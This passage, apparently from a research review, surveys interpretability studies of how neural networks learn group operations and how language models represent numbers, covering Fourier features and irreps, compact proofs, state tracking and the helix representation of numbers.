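This makes it possible to explain why the network's answers are right. For the standard irrep, the logit of an answer $c$ works out as a constant minus the penalty

$$\sum_{s=1}^{5} \text{ReLU}\left(v_{k(s)} - v_{j(s)}\right)$$

Here $j(s)$ is the position to which the first shuffle moves the card from position $s$, and $k(s)$ is the position from which the second shuffle would take it to the place that $c$ requires. These positions are equal for every card if the answer is right, so the penalty is zero, and they differ for at least two cards if it is wrong. Since $j$ and $k$ each run through all five positions, the differences $v_{k(s)} - v_{j(s)}$ add up to zero, so if the five numbers are distinct, every wrong answer has at least one positive difference and therefore a penalty. With the numbers from the example, the smallest such penalty is 2, whichever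 two shuffles the network receives. The circuit never has to multiply two matrices. Its logits follow the trace only roughly, because the penalty depends on which cards are out of place as well as how many.

The circuit's size may explain the preference that puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Multiplying the standard irrep by the sign turns some vectors into their opposites, so the smallest set has ten vectors instead of five, and a complete circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25. Wu and colleagues report that ranking the irreps of $S_5$ by the size of their smallest set gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learned them. They noticed this after seeing the frequencies, and the ranking covers only a few irreps, so it would be worth testing on another group.

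### Compact proofs as a test

Ablations and interventions had not settled the disagreement. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. They therefore used a stricter test, a compact proof, on the reasoning that researchers who understand a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work than trying every input.

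Trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles gives the exact accuracy, but requires no understanding. The compact proof works as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the proposed circuit exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer. Because of the symmetry of the circuit, the margin is the same for all pairs, so one pair is enough.
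3. For each pair, calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones in favour of a wrong answer.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

A mistaken explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because if the idealised network matches the real one poorly, the limits in step 3 are large and the guaranteed accuracy is low. For a group with $|G|$ elements and a network with $m$ neurons, the computation needed for the guarantee grows as $m|G|^2$, compared with $m|G|^3$ for trying every pair.

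Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$, and all were almost perfectly accurate. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. A proof based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any of the networks. The researchers also could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account, which treats the ReLU step as a black box. They caution that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and some of their choices may have been too pessimistic.

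The 55 networks without a 95% guarantee may likewise use a variant of the circuit or something else, and the proof doesn't establish which. Most of the guarantees were either close to 100% or zero, and the researchers found two common causes of failure when they inspected the networks. In some networks, $\mathbf{a}$ varied from neuron to neuron. The five numbers then differ too, and the argument that every wrong answer incurs a penalty no longer holds. These networks tended to have higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. In others, neurons for some pairs of vectors were missing. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, much as Yip and colleagues' networks approximate an integral.

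Of the 100 networks, 55 had neither deviation, though these are not the same 55 that lacked a 95% guarantee. The guarantee averaged 91.7% for the networks with neither deviation and 50.4% for all 100, so the 45 with a deviation must have had guarantees of practically zero. The other ten networks that fell short of 95% seemed to fit the explanation.

How universal the algorithm is therefore depends on how detailed the description is. All the networks Wu and colleagues examined had neurons built from single irreps, and all had neurons that were nearly constant on cosets. Only about half demonstrably combined those neurons as the full explanation requires, even though the group, design and training procedure were the same.

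### Dihedral groups and beyond

Dihedral groups are a natural next step after modular addition, because the rotations of a polygon with $n$ sides combine by addition modulo $n$, while the reflections make the order matter. McCracken, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, found that the inputs to neurons in MLPs concentrate on cosets or on approximate cosets, a looser notion McCracken and colleagues had introduced for modular addition. A follow-up, *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication*, reports that transformers and MLPs learn the same algorithm. Each cluster of neurons solves a smaller problem, narrowing the answer down to a class of elements, and the logits add up the results. The number of clusters grows only logarithmically.

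Researchers have reported similar patterns for other groups. An elementary $p$-group consists of lists of numbers added place by place modulo a prime $p$. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary $p$ groups reveals algorithmic structure* (2026), McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues describe the algorithm for these groups as a multidimensional Chinese Remainder Theorem. For the even shuffles, according to a 2026 paper listed by Mila, the internal representations are Schreier coset graphs, whose nodes are the cosets of a subgroup and whose edges show how group elements move them. This seems close to Wu and colleagues' result, because each vector in one of their sets also corresponds to a coset.

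The dihedral follow-up conjectures that networks will learn a divide-and-conquer algorithm for every group. The results so far fit the conjecture, but the notion of an approximate coset is flexible, and two networks that both use approximate cosets may still combine their neurons differently. *How a network learns a finite group*, an unreviewed first project, compared a dihedral group with another group whose irreps have the same traces. It found that cosets added no information beyond the irreps the networks used, although the dihedral group was easier to learn (129 of 138 runs generalised, against 112 for the other group).

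A network that learns to combine a group's elements may not represent everything a mathematician would want to know about the group. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) recovered some abstract structure from small networks trained on group operations but could not extract the concept of the identity element.

### Long sequences of shuffles

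The networks discussed so far combine two elements, but following a ball under five cups requires combining a long sequence of shuffles. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformer language models, some of which had already learned from ordinary text, to read such a sequence and give the arrangement after every shuffle. The task matters because, by a theorem Barrington proved in 1986, many other problems that involve tracking a changing state, such as evaluating true-or-false expressions, can be turned into tracking five or more shuffled objects. Unlike shuffles, many everyday updates, such as overwriting a variable in a program, can't be reversed. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses monoids, which are like groups but don't require inverses, to grade a wider range of such tasks.

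Li, Guo and Andreas considered four algorithms that a transformer might use:

- The sequential algorithm applies one shuffle per layer, so eight shuffles take about eight layers.
- The parallel algorithm finds the result in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. This is possible with three objects but, as far as complexity theorists know, not with five.
- The associative algorithm combines neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, so eight shuffles take three layers. It works because $abcd = (ab)(cd)$.
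- The parity-associative algorithm first determines whether the result is an even or odd shuffle, which takes a fixed number of layers because it only requires adding up the parities of the individual shuffles. It then finds the rest of the answer by combining shuffles as the associative algorithm does.

There is a theoretical reason to expect deep networks to use the pairing strategy. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove that a two-layer network needs a number of neurons that grows exponentially with sequence length, and they construct deeper networks that avoid this by combining neighbouring pairs. The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

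Linear probes applied after each layer should give different results for each algorithm. After layer $l$, a probe for the current arrangement should be accurate at about the first $l$ positions under the sequential algorithm and the first $2^l$ under the associative one. Under the parity-associative algorithm, the number of positions where the arrangement can be read should also double with each layer, but a probe for parity should become accurate at every position after a fixed number of layers.

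Li, Guo and Andreas also used activation patching. They changed the first shuffle in a sequence, then restored the original internal representations in one layer, from the first position up to some later one. If the network uses the associative algorithm, the number of positions they must restore to recover the original answer should grow exponentially from layer to layer. The parity-associative algorithm should show the same pattern when the new shuffle has the same parity as the one it replaced. When the parity differs, they should have to restore the entire sequence in all but the early layers, because after those layers each position holds its own copy of the parity.

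Models of various sizes and designs, with different kinds of pretraining, consistently learned either the associative or the parity-associative algorithm. None showed evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithm, even where a transformer could in theory have implemented it. The parity that some models use is the same information as the sign irrep, which the two-shuffle networks also learned first.

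Chance largely determines which of the two algorithms a model learns, but the researchers could influence the outcome by first training the model on an intermediate task that encouraged or discouraged the use of parity. Which algorithm a model learns can greatly affect its accuracy on long sequences, because models seem to implement the second stage of the parity-associative algorithm unreliably. Models that use this algorithm also differ from run to run in how they encode the information that remains after parity, and the researchers suspect that some of them combine it by rules of thumb or memorisation.

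## Why does training produce these features, and what decides which ones a run keeps?

Networks trained on the same group build their neurons from the same family of features, which are sines and cosines for modular addition and irreps for groups in general. But separate runs keep different members of that family. The family seems to follow from the task and from how gradient training works, while the members a run keeps depend at least partly on its random initial weights.

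### The largest margin

Once a network answers every training pair correctly, it can still reduce its loss by widening the margin between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong logit. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked which weights give the largest margin for their size, and used the answer to explain why networks learn Fourier features and irreps.

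The reasoning is easiest to follow for a single neuron that squares its input. It has three sets of weights: one for the first number, one for the second and one for the answers. Each set is a mixture of frequencies. Let $\alpha_k$, $\alpha'_k$ and $\beta_k$ be the magnitudes of frequency $k$ in the three sets. Averaged over all pairs, the neuron's contribution to the right answer's lead over the average answer is proportional to

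$$\sum_k \alpha_k\,\alpha'_k\,\beta_k \cos D_k$$

where $D_k$ is the phase mismatch, meaning the sum of the two input phases minus the output phase. In Gromov's solution the mismatch is zero.

Suppose the squared magnitudes in each set add up to 1. A neuron with one aligned frequency then scores 1. If it splits its weights equally between two frequencies, each magnitude is 0.71, each frequency contributes 0.35, and the total is 0.71. The highest-scoring neuron therefore has a single frequency.

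The network as a whole has to score the correct answer above the closest wrong one, not just above the average wrong one, and this favours variety across neurons. In the earlier example modulo 7, adding a second frequency widened the margin much more than doubling the weight on the first. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports the same pattern for networks that the researchers built with 128 neurons to add modulo 23. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 on average with four, and $7.4 \times 10^{-15}$ with all 11.

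The result also depends on how we measure the size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues used a non-standard measure, the $\ell_{2,3}$ norm, which cubes the length of each neuron's weight vector before adding them up. Doubling all the weights of a squaring neuron makes both its output and its penalty under this measure eight times as large, so the penalty for a given total output is the same however the neurons divide it. Ordinary weight decay uses squares, so the penalty rises only fourfold, and one strong neuron has a smaller penalty than several weak ones that produce the same total output. A theorem proved for the $\ell_{2,3}$ norm therefore may not hold for weight decay.

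A margin argument shows which weights are best, but not that training finds them. It requires no assumption about the initial weights, but it requires enough neurons to build the best network. It also seems to predict too many frequencies for some architectures. By the reasoning above, a network that adds modulo 113 should use all 56 frequencies, but Nanda and colleagues' transformer kept five.

### Symmetry

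In *Harmonics of Learning* (2024), Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues start from symmetry instead. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* summarises their result as showing that a network's invariance under a finite group can force its weights to recover the group's Fourier transform.

Modular addition shows why symmetry and waves are connected. Shifting a cosine of frequency $k$ by any number of places gives a mixture of the cosine and sine of the same frequency. But each shift of a feature such as "the number is less than 5" produces a new feature. The smallest sets of features that are closed under every shift are the sine and cosine pairs, one pair for each frequency. For other groups, the irreps play the same role.

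This kind of argument concerns the finished network, so it doesn't depend on a particular loss or on the initial weights. But it assumes that the network is symmetric. A network that adds can't give the same output when we shift only an input, because adding 1 to an input has to add 1 to the answer. Its logits can stay the same if we shift an input and the candidate answer together. Even a network that is right on every pair of inputs could lack this symmetry, because the correct answer's margin over the others could vary irregularly from pair to pair. We would still need to explain why training leads to a symmetric network.

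### What gradient training does to a neuron

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, from June 2026, addresses training directly and covers every finite group. The proof has four main steps:

1. While all the logits are close to zero, reducing the cross-entropy loss is almost the same as increasing the average margin.
2. Each neuron's share of the average margin is a sum with one term per irrep. This is the formula above with matrices in place of single numbers. Training climbs this quantity.
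3. The climb can only end where the slope is zero. The researchers sort these points into five classes and show that training almost never ends in four of them. Some would require the initial weights to satisfy exact equalities, which random weights have zero probability of doing. Others are saddle points, from which at least one direction still leads upward.
4. In the remaining class, the neuron has a single irrep (together with its mirror image, if that counts separately), and its matrix of coefficients has rank one.

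The rank-one condition strongly restricts a neuron's weights. Without it, a neuron that uses the standard irrep of $S_5$ could have 16 independent coefficients. With it, the neuron's weight for a shuffle comes from taking one fixed vector, applying the shuffle's matrix to it, and measuring the result along another fixed direction. Wu and colleagues had already found neurons of this form in trained ReLU networks. The paper containing the proof also reports a test on a group with 21 elements, some of whose irreps have three rows. The neurons settled on single irreps with coefficients close to rank one, as predicted.

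The proof applies to each neuron separately, so this part of it doesn't require a wide network. Its setting otherwise differs greatly from the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied.

| | The proof | Nanda and colleagues' transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Squaring | ReLU, after attention |
| Inputs | Each neuron has its own weight for every element | All neurons share learned embeddings |
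| Training data | Every pair | 30% of pairs |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, approximated for small logits | Cross-entropy with weight decay |
| Initial weights | Random directions of fixed length, with a small output scale | Ordinary random weights |
| Order of training | Directions first, then the output scale | All weights together |

The approximation in the first step leaves a gap. The researchers bound its error for any fixed training time, but the bound grows with time, and the neurons reach a single irrep only as training time goes to infinity. Their experiments suggest that the gap doesn't matter much in small networks.

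*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports that, in practice, squaring networks also often train unstably, because a few neurons with well-aligned phases grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. ReLU networks train more reliably and come close to the predicted pattern. A ReLU neuron that starts with a single frequency keeps it as the main one, but picks up small components at multiples of that frequency, such as three and five times it in the input weights.

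### Which frequency a neuron keeps

The proof shows that a neuron ends up with one irrep, but not which one. For modular addition, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* answers this with equations for the growth of each frequency in a squaring neuron. The neuron uses the same weights for both numbers, so frequency $k$ has one input magnitude $\alpha$, one output magnitude $\beta$ and one mismatch $D$. While the weights are small,

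$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = 2n\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = n\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = -n\left(4\beta + \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D$$

where $n$ is the modulus. (The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its equations for the separate phases give a plus.) No other frequency appears in these equations, so each grows as if the others were absent.

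The first two equations create a feedback loop in which larger magnitudes grow faster. The factor $\cos D$ determines how soon this growth begins. A frequency with zero mismatch grows at full speed from the start, while one with a mismatch above 90 degrees shrinks until the phase changes described by the third equation bring the mismatch below 90 degrees. The table below gives the solution for three frequencies whose magnitudes all start at the same value.

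| Initial mismatch | Output magnitude when the first frequency has grown 10-fold | When it has grown 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 | 100 |
| 60° | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| 120° | 1.6 | 1.9 |

(Output magnitudes are multiples of the starting value.) A frequency with a moderate lead soon dominates, even though the frequencies don't interfere with each other. The researchers call this a lottery ticket mechanism because each frequency's chance of dominating depends on its random starting values.

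They prove that if all frequencies start with equal magnitudes, the one with the smallest mismatch will very probably dominate the neuron. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that for commutative groups, the irrep with the largest initial magnitude dominates if all the phases start aligned. With ordinary random weights, both the magnitudes and the phases vary, and neither theorem shows how to weigh a larger magnitude against a smaller mismatch.

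The experiments cover this mixed case. The researchers tracked every frequency in one neuron from small random weights, and the eventual winner had started with a fairly large magnitude and a small mismatch. They also varied these two starting values systematically and found that the magnitude after 10,000 steps was higher when the initial magnitude was larger and the initial mismatch smaller. Both results support the equations, but neither shows how often the winner could be predicted across a whole network.

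The equations also assume that training uses every pair. The researchers trained a ReLU network on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. By the time it had memorised the training data, single frequencies had begun to stand out in its neurons, but there was also noise at other frequencies. Weight decay then removed the noise. This suggests that training selects the frequencies well before the network generalises.

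### Frequencies as competitors

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* which frequencies survive in a network as a whole. They trained networks with learned embeddings and two hidden layers to add modulo 59, where there are 29 frequencies. All 29 were present in the random initial embeddings at similar strengths, but typically only three to five remained after training.

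To test how much the initial embeddings determine which frequencies a network keeps, the researchers made ten random embedding tables and trained 50 networks from each, with new random weights in the other layers and a new choice of training data each time. Frequencies that were stronger in the initial table survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85 between initial strength and survival rate. The embeddings did not fully determine the outcome, because some frequencies survived in only some of the 50 runs from the same table.

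They then changed the strength of one frequency before training. It survived in nearly every run when they made it much stronger than the others, and rarely when they made it much weaker. This is better evidence than the correlation because it shows that initial strength itself affects whether a frequency survives.

Frequencies that shrank more slowly in the first four training steps were also more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used both initial strength and early change in strength separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. But if only three to five of 29 frequencies survive, always guessing that a frequency will disappear is right 83% to 90% of the time. So unless the test had similar numbers of survivors and non-survivors, the classifier may have done no better than this constant guess.

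Ding and colleagues compare the frequencies to species competing for resources. They first tried equations like those that ecologists use for predators and prey, but these had so many free coefficients that they overfitted. A simpler linear model worked better:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j A_{ij}x_j + b_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the strength of frequency $i$ in the embeddings, and a negative $A_{ij}$ means that frequency $i$ tends to shrink when frequency $j$ is strong. The model reproduced the first 1,000 training steps well, even with most coefficients set to zero. Some pairs of frequencies hindered each other and others helped. The researchers fitted the coefficients to runs they had already observed, so the model describes how the frequencies changed but does not predict which will survive in a new run.

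The comparison with resources is more useful for explaining how many frequencies survive. More survived when the embeddings had more dimensions. With no weight decay, every frequency survived and the network failed to generalise. Fewer survived as the researchers increased weight decay.

Frequencies that start with almost no strength can also recover. In one experiment, the researchers removed every frequency from the initial embeddings except the one that had ended up strongest in an earlier run. Others returned during training, and the network finished with four. When the researchers kept the two strongest, the network learned the task with just those two. When they kept two random frequencies instead, it finished with at least three.

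The finding that frequencies affect each other seems to contradict the equations in the previous section, where each frequency grows independently. Two differences between the networks could explain this. The equations describe neurons that each have their own weights for every number, and those weights start out tiny. In Ding and colleagues' networks, the initial weights were large, and all the neurons took their input from the same embedding table, so a frequency that disappeared from the table was lost to every neuron. This might also be why learned embeddings reduced the number of frequencies in McCracken and colleagues' networks. Nobody has yet proved a version of the lottery result for shared embeddings.

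### A change of one part in a million

Predicting the final network from its initial weights may require knowing those weights very precisely. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) trained a network to add modulo 59, then retrained it with the same seed but with random noise added to the initial weights. Even when the noise had a standard deviation of $10^{-6}$, everything from the second layer to the output looked quite different in the final network, although its modules (groups of connected neurons) were mostly in the same positions. The researchers conjecture that training has many branching points, where a tiny difference can lead to a different solution.

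The lottery mechanism shouldn't be this sensitive. If a neuron's 29 mismatches are random, the smallest two differ by 6 degrees on average, so noise of one millionth would change the winner only if those two were almost equal. The difference that Liu and colleagues saw probably arose later in training or from their unusual training method. They gave the neurons positions in space, penalised each connection according to its length, and regularly swapped neurons to shorten the connections. A tiny change in the weights could change whether a swap happens, which could make two runs diverge.

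The experiment is also informal. The researchers compared drawings of the networks' connections and gave no statistics. They did not report whether the perturbed networks used different frequencies, so the wiring could have changed without changing the features. Networks trained with different seeds varied in detail but shared some properties, such as usually having an odd number of modules. A useful follow-up would repeat the test with ordinary training and list each run's frequencies.

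### Predicting a distribution or a particular set

For addition modulo a prime, the relabelling symmetry described earlier implies that every frequency should be equally likely to survive training, as long as the initial weights and training data don't favour particular numbers. We can predict this without any theory of training, and Yip and colleagues' runs fit the prediction. But the symmetry doesn't determine how many frequencies a network keeps.

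*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves a stronger result for very wide networks trained on commutative groups with an odd number of elements. Under the proof's assumptions, the neurons spread evenly over all the frequencies and phases. Two wide networks with different seeds would then have the same features and nearly the same logits, though their individual neurons need not match. The theory also predicts that, apart from a constant, the logit is 2 for the right answer and 1 for each of the answers $2a$ and $2b$. For 4 + 5 modulo 7, the answer 2 should have the highest logit, with 1 and 3 tied for second.

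This prediction fails for the transformers in earlier experiments. If each of 512 neurons had one of the 56 frequencies modulo 113, independently and at random, all 56 would appear in more than 99% of runs. The 512 neurons in Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five. Something must have made the neurons' frequencies depend on one another, and the shared embeddings are an obvious candidate.

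The theory also doesn't fully explain results for groups whose irreps differ in size. A larger irrep has more matrix entries, so it starts with a larger share of the random weights. In the researchers' experiments on the shuffles of four objects, neurons learned larger irreps more often, although smaller ones could reach a higher average margin. But in Chughtai and colleagues' runs on the shuffles of five objects, the largest irrep never appeared and the one-row sign irrep was among the most common. The two studies differ in the group, the activation and the use of weight decay, and the first counts neurons while the second counts whole networks, so we can't tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

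To predict exactly which frequencies a run will keep, researchers would need its initial weights and a theory of how its neurons interact. So far they can make only approximate predictions. The initial weights of a single squaring neuron are a good guide to the frequency it will end up with, but the initial embeddings of a whole network give only the odds that each frequency will remain after training.

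## Do different language models represent numbers alike?

The networks in the previous sections learned only how to combine the elements of a group. Language models learn from text, where a number can be a price, a date or a page reference, so its size matters as well as its remainders. Researchers have found both kinds of information in many models, with size represented by a direction that orders the numbers and remainders by waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Language models share these periods, whereas separately trained modular-addition networks mostly use different frequencies. But nearly all the evidence comes from models that differ in many ways at once, and very little from runs that differ only in the seed.

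### Magnitude

Zhu, Dai and Sui gave three language models addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits, and trained linear probes to read the numbers from the models' internal representations (*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, 2024). The probes' estimates correlated very highly with the true values, even in the first layer. But in every layer, fewer than half of the estimates were within 1% of the true number.

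Both results are possible because the probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number. For numbers of two to ten digits, this logarithm runs from about 3.3 to 33.2. If the values are spread evenly over that range, a probe with a typical error of 0.5 still explains 99.7% of the variance, even though an error that size makes its estimate of the number 41% too high or 29% too low. The paper's title is easy to misread because "linearly" describes the probe, which predicts the logarithm rather than the number.

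The fit also depends on the text. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that similar probes on Mistral-7B explained over 99.8% of the variance on a purpose-built set of numbers in decimal and scientific notation, but only 51% for numbers in scientific papers. The paper attributes the near-perfect fit to the probes overfitting to very specific prompt formats.

A linear probe for the logarithm doesn't show how the model itself spaces numbers, because the researcher chose the scale. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, therefore used PCA, which doesn't receive the values. They were looking for a counterpart to the human mental number line, on which, according to a well-known hypothesis in psychology, small numbers are further apart than large ones. They took groups of numbers around successive powers of ten, found each group's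 average position along the first principal component, and fitted the gaps between neighbouring groups with the formula

$$\text{gap}_i \approx \alpha\,\beta^i$$

On an evenly spaced line, each gap would be about ten times as large as the one before, so $\beta$ would be 10. On a logarithmic line, all the gaps would be equal and $\beta$ would be 1. A value below 1 means even stronger compression. As a control, the researchers repeated the analysis with random letter strings that were as long, in tokens, as the numbers.

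| Model | Rank correlation of position and value | $\beta$ for numbers | $\beta$ for random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.47 |

All six models compress large numbers, and all except Llama-3.1-8B keep the numbers in nearly the right order. The degree of compression varies a lot, and only Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are close to logarithmic. But the component barely orders the numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, so its $\beta$ is not very informative.

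The random letters raise a more serious doubt, because five of the six models compress them more than a logarithm would, even though they have no numerical value. Around powers of ten, a number's logarithm is almost the same as its number of digits, so a model that represented only the string's length could produce a similar line. Numbers and letters differ more clearly in how much of the variation lies along a single direction, which was 31% to 60% for numbers and 16% to 24% for letters.

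*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) attributes 55% to 63% of the variance in the distances between a model's internal representations of different numbers to the logarithm of the numbers, and only 8% to 15% to the number of digits. This is better evidence that models encode magnitude itself. The paper also argues that the linear and logarithmic findings are compatible, because a logarithmic curve looks straight over a short range.

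A vision network can have number-selective neurons without any training. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network designed for visual object recognition*, showed pictures of dots to a network trained only to classify photographs. Some of its neurons responded most strongly to one particular number of dots, and less strongly the further the number was from that one. This suggested that the network had acquired a sense of number by learning to recognise objects. But Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, found the same kind of neuron in a network with random weights. Such a network already has some neurons whose activity rises with the number of dots and others whose activity falls, and combining the two kinds can produce a neuron that peaks in between. Finding number-selective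 neurons in two trained vision networks is therefore not evidence that either of them learned to count.

This warning applies more to some findings about language models than to others. Before training, each number token has a random embedding, so if two models arrange the same thousand number tokens in the same way, the arrangement must come from training. But when a number is several tokens long, even an untrained model passes on some information about its length. AlQuabeh and colleagues' control used random letters in trained models, but running the numbers through untrained models would test for this effect more directly.

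Zhu and colleagues also tested whether models use the magnitude that probes can detect. They shifted Mistral-7B's internal representations along the probe's direction in six consecutive layers, and the model's answer increased in up to 73% of cases. This shows that the direction affects the answer, but an increase of any size counted as a success.

Mistral-7B reads numbers one digit at a time, and by the second digit of 9999, a probe can read the value 99. If the model used that value, patching the internal representation from this position into the same position in 5678 should turn the number into 9978. Instead, the model answered as if the number were 5978, with only the second digit changed.

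### Digits and remainders

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from models' mistakes. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. If the correct answer was 833, a typical mistake was 823 or 633, not 834. When the model had to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, it was wrong 6% of the time if they differed in the units and 8% if they differed in the hundreds. A model that compared positions on a number line should make far fewer errors when the hundreds differ.

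The researchers then trained a separate circular probe for each digit on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested the probes on the other 200. On average, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral-7B. In most other bases, accuracy was at most about 20%. Numbers in this range have up to four digits in base 10 but at most three in base 13 or 14, so base 10's higher accuracy didn't come from having fewer digits to predict. A probe that used a single circle with 2,000 positions recovered the whole number less than 1% of the time, but neighbouring positions on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so even a small error gives the wrong number.

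Mistral-7B's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, which might lead the model to encode numbers digit by digit. Llama 3 8B has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its tokens don't show that 371 and 471 end in the same digit. Both models still encode digits in circles, which suggests that this encoding doesn't depend on seeing the digits one at a time.

Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama 3 8B uses these circles. They moved the point for one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to the digit (modulo 10) and turn 375 into 325, for example. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, and came close in about half. The circles clearly affect the output, but the low rate of exact changes means the model may also store copies of the number elsewhere.

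In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) used Fourier transforms to find periodic structure in language models' number embeddings. Their main model was GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they trained further on addition until it was 99.7% accurate. Its embeddings had peaks at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and those of the other pre-trained models they examined had similar peaks.

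These periods are all related to a number's last digit. Any pattern that depends only on that digit repeats every ten numbers and can be built from waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. The embeddings contained all of these except 3.33, and the outputs of a version of GPT-2-XL trained on multiplication also contained 3.33. The peaks and Levy and Geva's circles for the last digit therefore probably reflect the same code.

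Zhou and colleagues tested what the waves do by removing them from the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. They counted waves with a period of about ten or less as fast and the rest as slow. The table gives the accuracy on addition.

| Waves removed | From both | From attention only | From MLP layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5.9% | 99.1% | 35.9% |
| Fast | 27.1% | 78.4% | 98.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the model still got the last digit right but was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in attention, it was always off by less than 6. The slow waves give the approximate size of the answer, and the fast ones determine the exact number.

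Training on addition alone did not produce the fast waves. GPT-2-XL, trained on the same problems from random weights, reached 94.4% accuracy without any sign of them, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small reached only 54% from random weights, but 100% in all five seeds when it was given the pre-trained model's number embeddings. These embeddings therefore reliably help with addition, but since all five seeds used the same ones, the result doesn't show whether a second pre-training run would have produced them too.

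This is the opposite of what happens in modular addition, where small networks repeatedly develop Fourier features from random weights. Ordinary addition never wraps around, so a network can mostly solve it using magnitude alone. The Fourier features in language models must come from something else, possibly their training text.

### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined magnitude and remainders in one formula. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Their formula for the internal representation of a number $a$ is

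$$h_a = C\,B(a)$$

where $B(a)$ is a short list containing $a$ itself and, for each of the periods $T = 2, 5, 10$ and $100$, the pair $\cos(2\pi a/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi a/T)$. The matrix $C$ gives each of the nine entries its own direction in the model. With a single period, the numbers would lie on a helix, going round a circle as they move along a line. With four periods, four circles share the same line. The researchers chose 2, 5 and 10 because of the peaks in GPT-J's Fourier transform. They chose 100 partly for the same reason and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

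For 37, the list is

$$B(37) = (37,\ -1,\ 0,\ -0.81,\ 0.59,\ -0.31,\ -0.95,\ -0.68,\ 0.73)$$

The −1 means that the number is odd. The next pair is the point at 144 degrees on the circle with period 5, which stands for a remainder of 2. The pair after that is at 252 degrees on the circle with period 10, so the last digit is 7. The last pair is at 133 degrees on the circle with period 100, 37% of the way round. To add 25, a model could add the two positions on the line and the two angles on each circle:

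| Component | 37 | 25 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 37 | 25 | 62 | The answer is about 62 |
| Period 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | It is even |
| Period 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Period 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | Its last digit is 2 |
| Period 100 | 133.2° | 90° | 223.2° | Its last two digits are 62 |

The line alone would be enough for addition if the model could read it precisely. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by fitting a line to GPT-J's internal representations of the numbers from 0 to 99. The line explained 99.7% of the variance, but adding positions along it solved fewer than 20% of the problems with sums below 100, while GPT-J solved more than 80%. The circles make up for the imprecision because neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10 and on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

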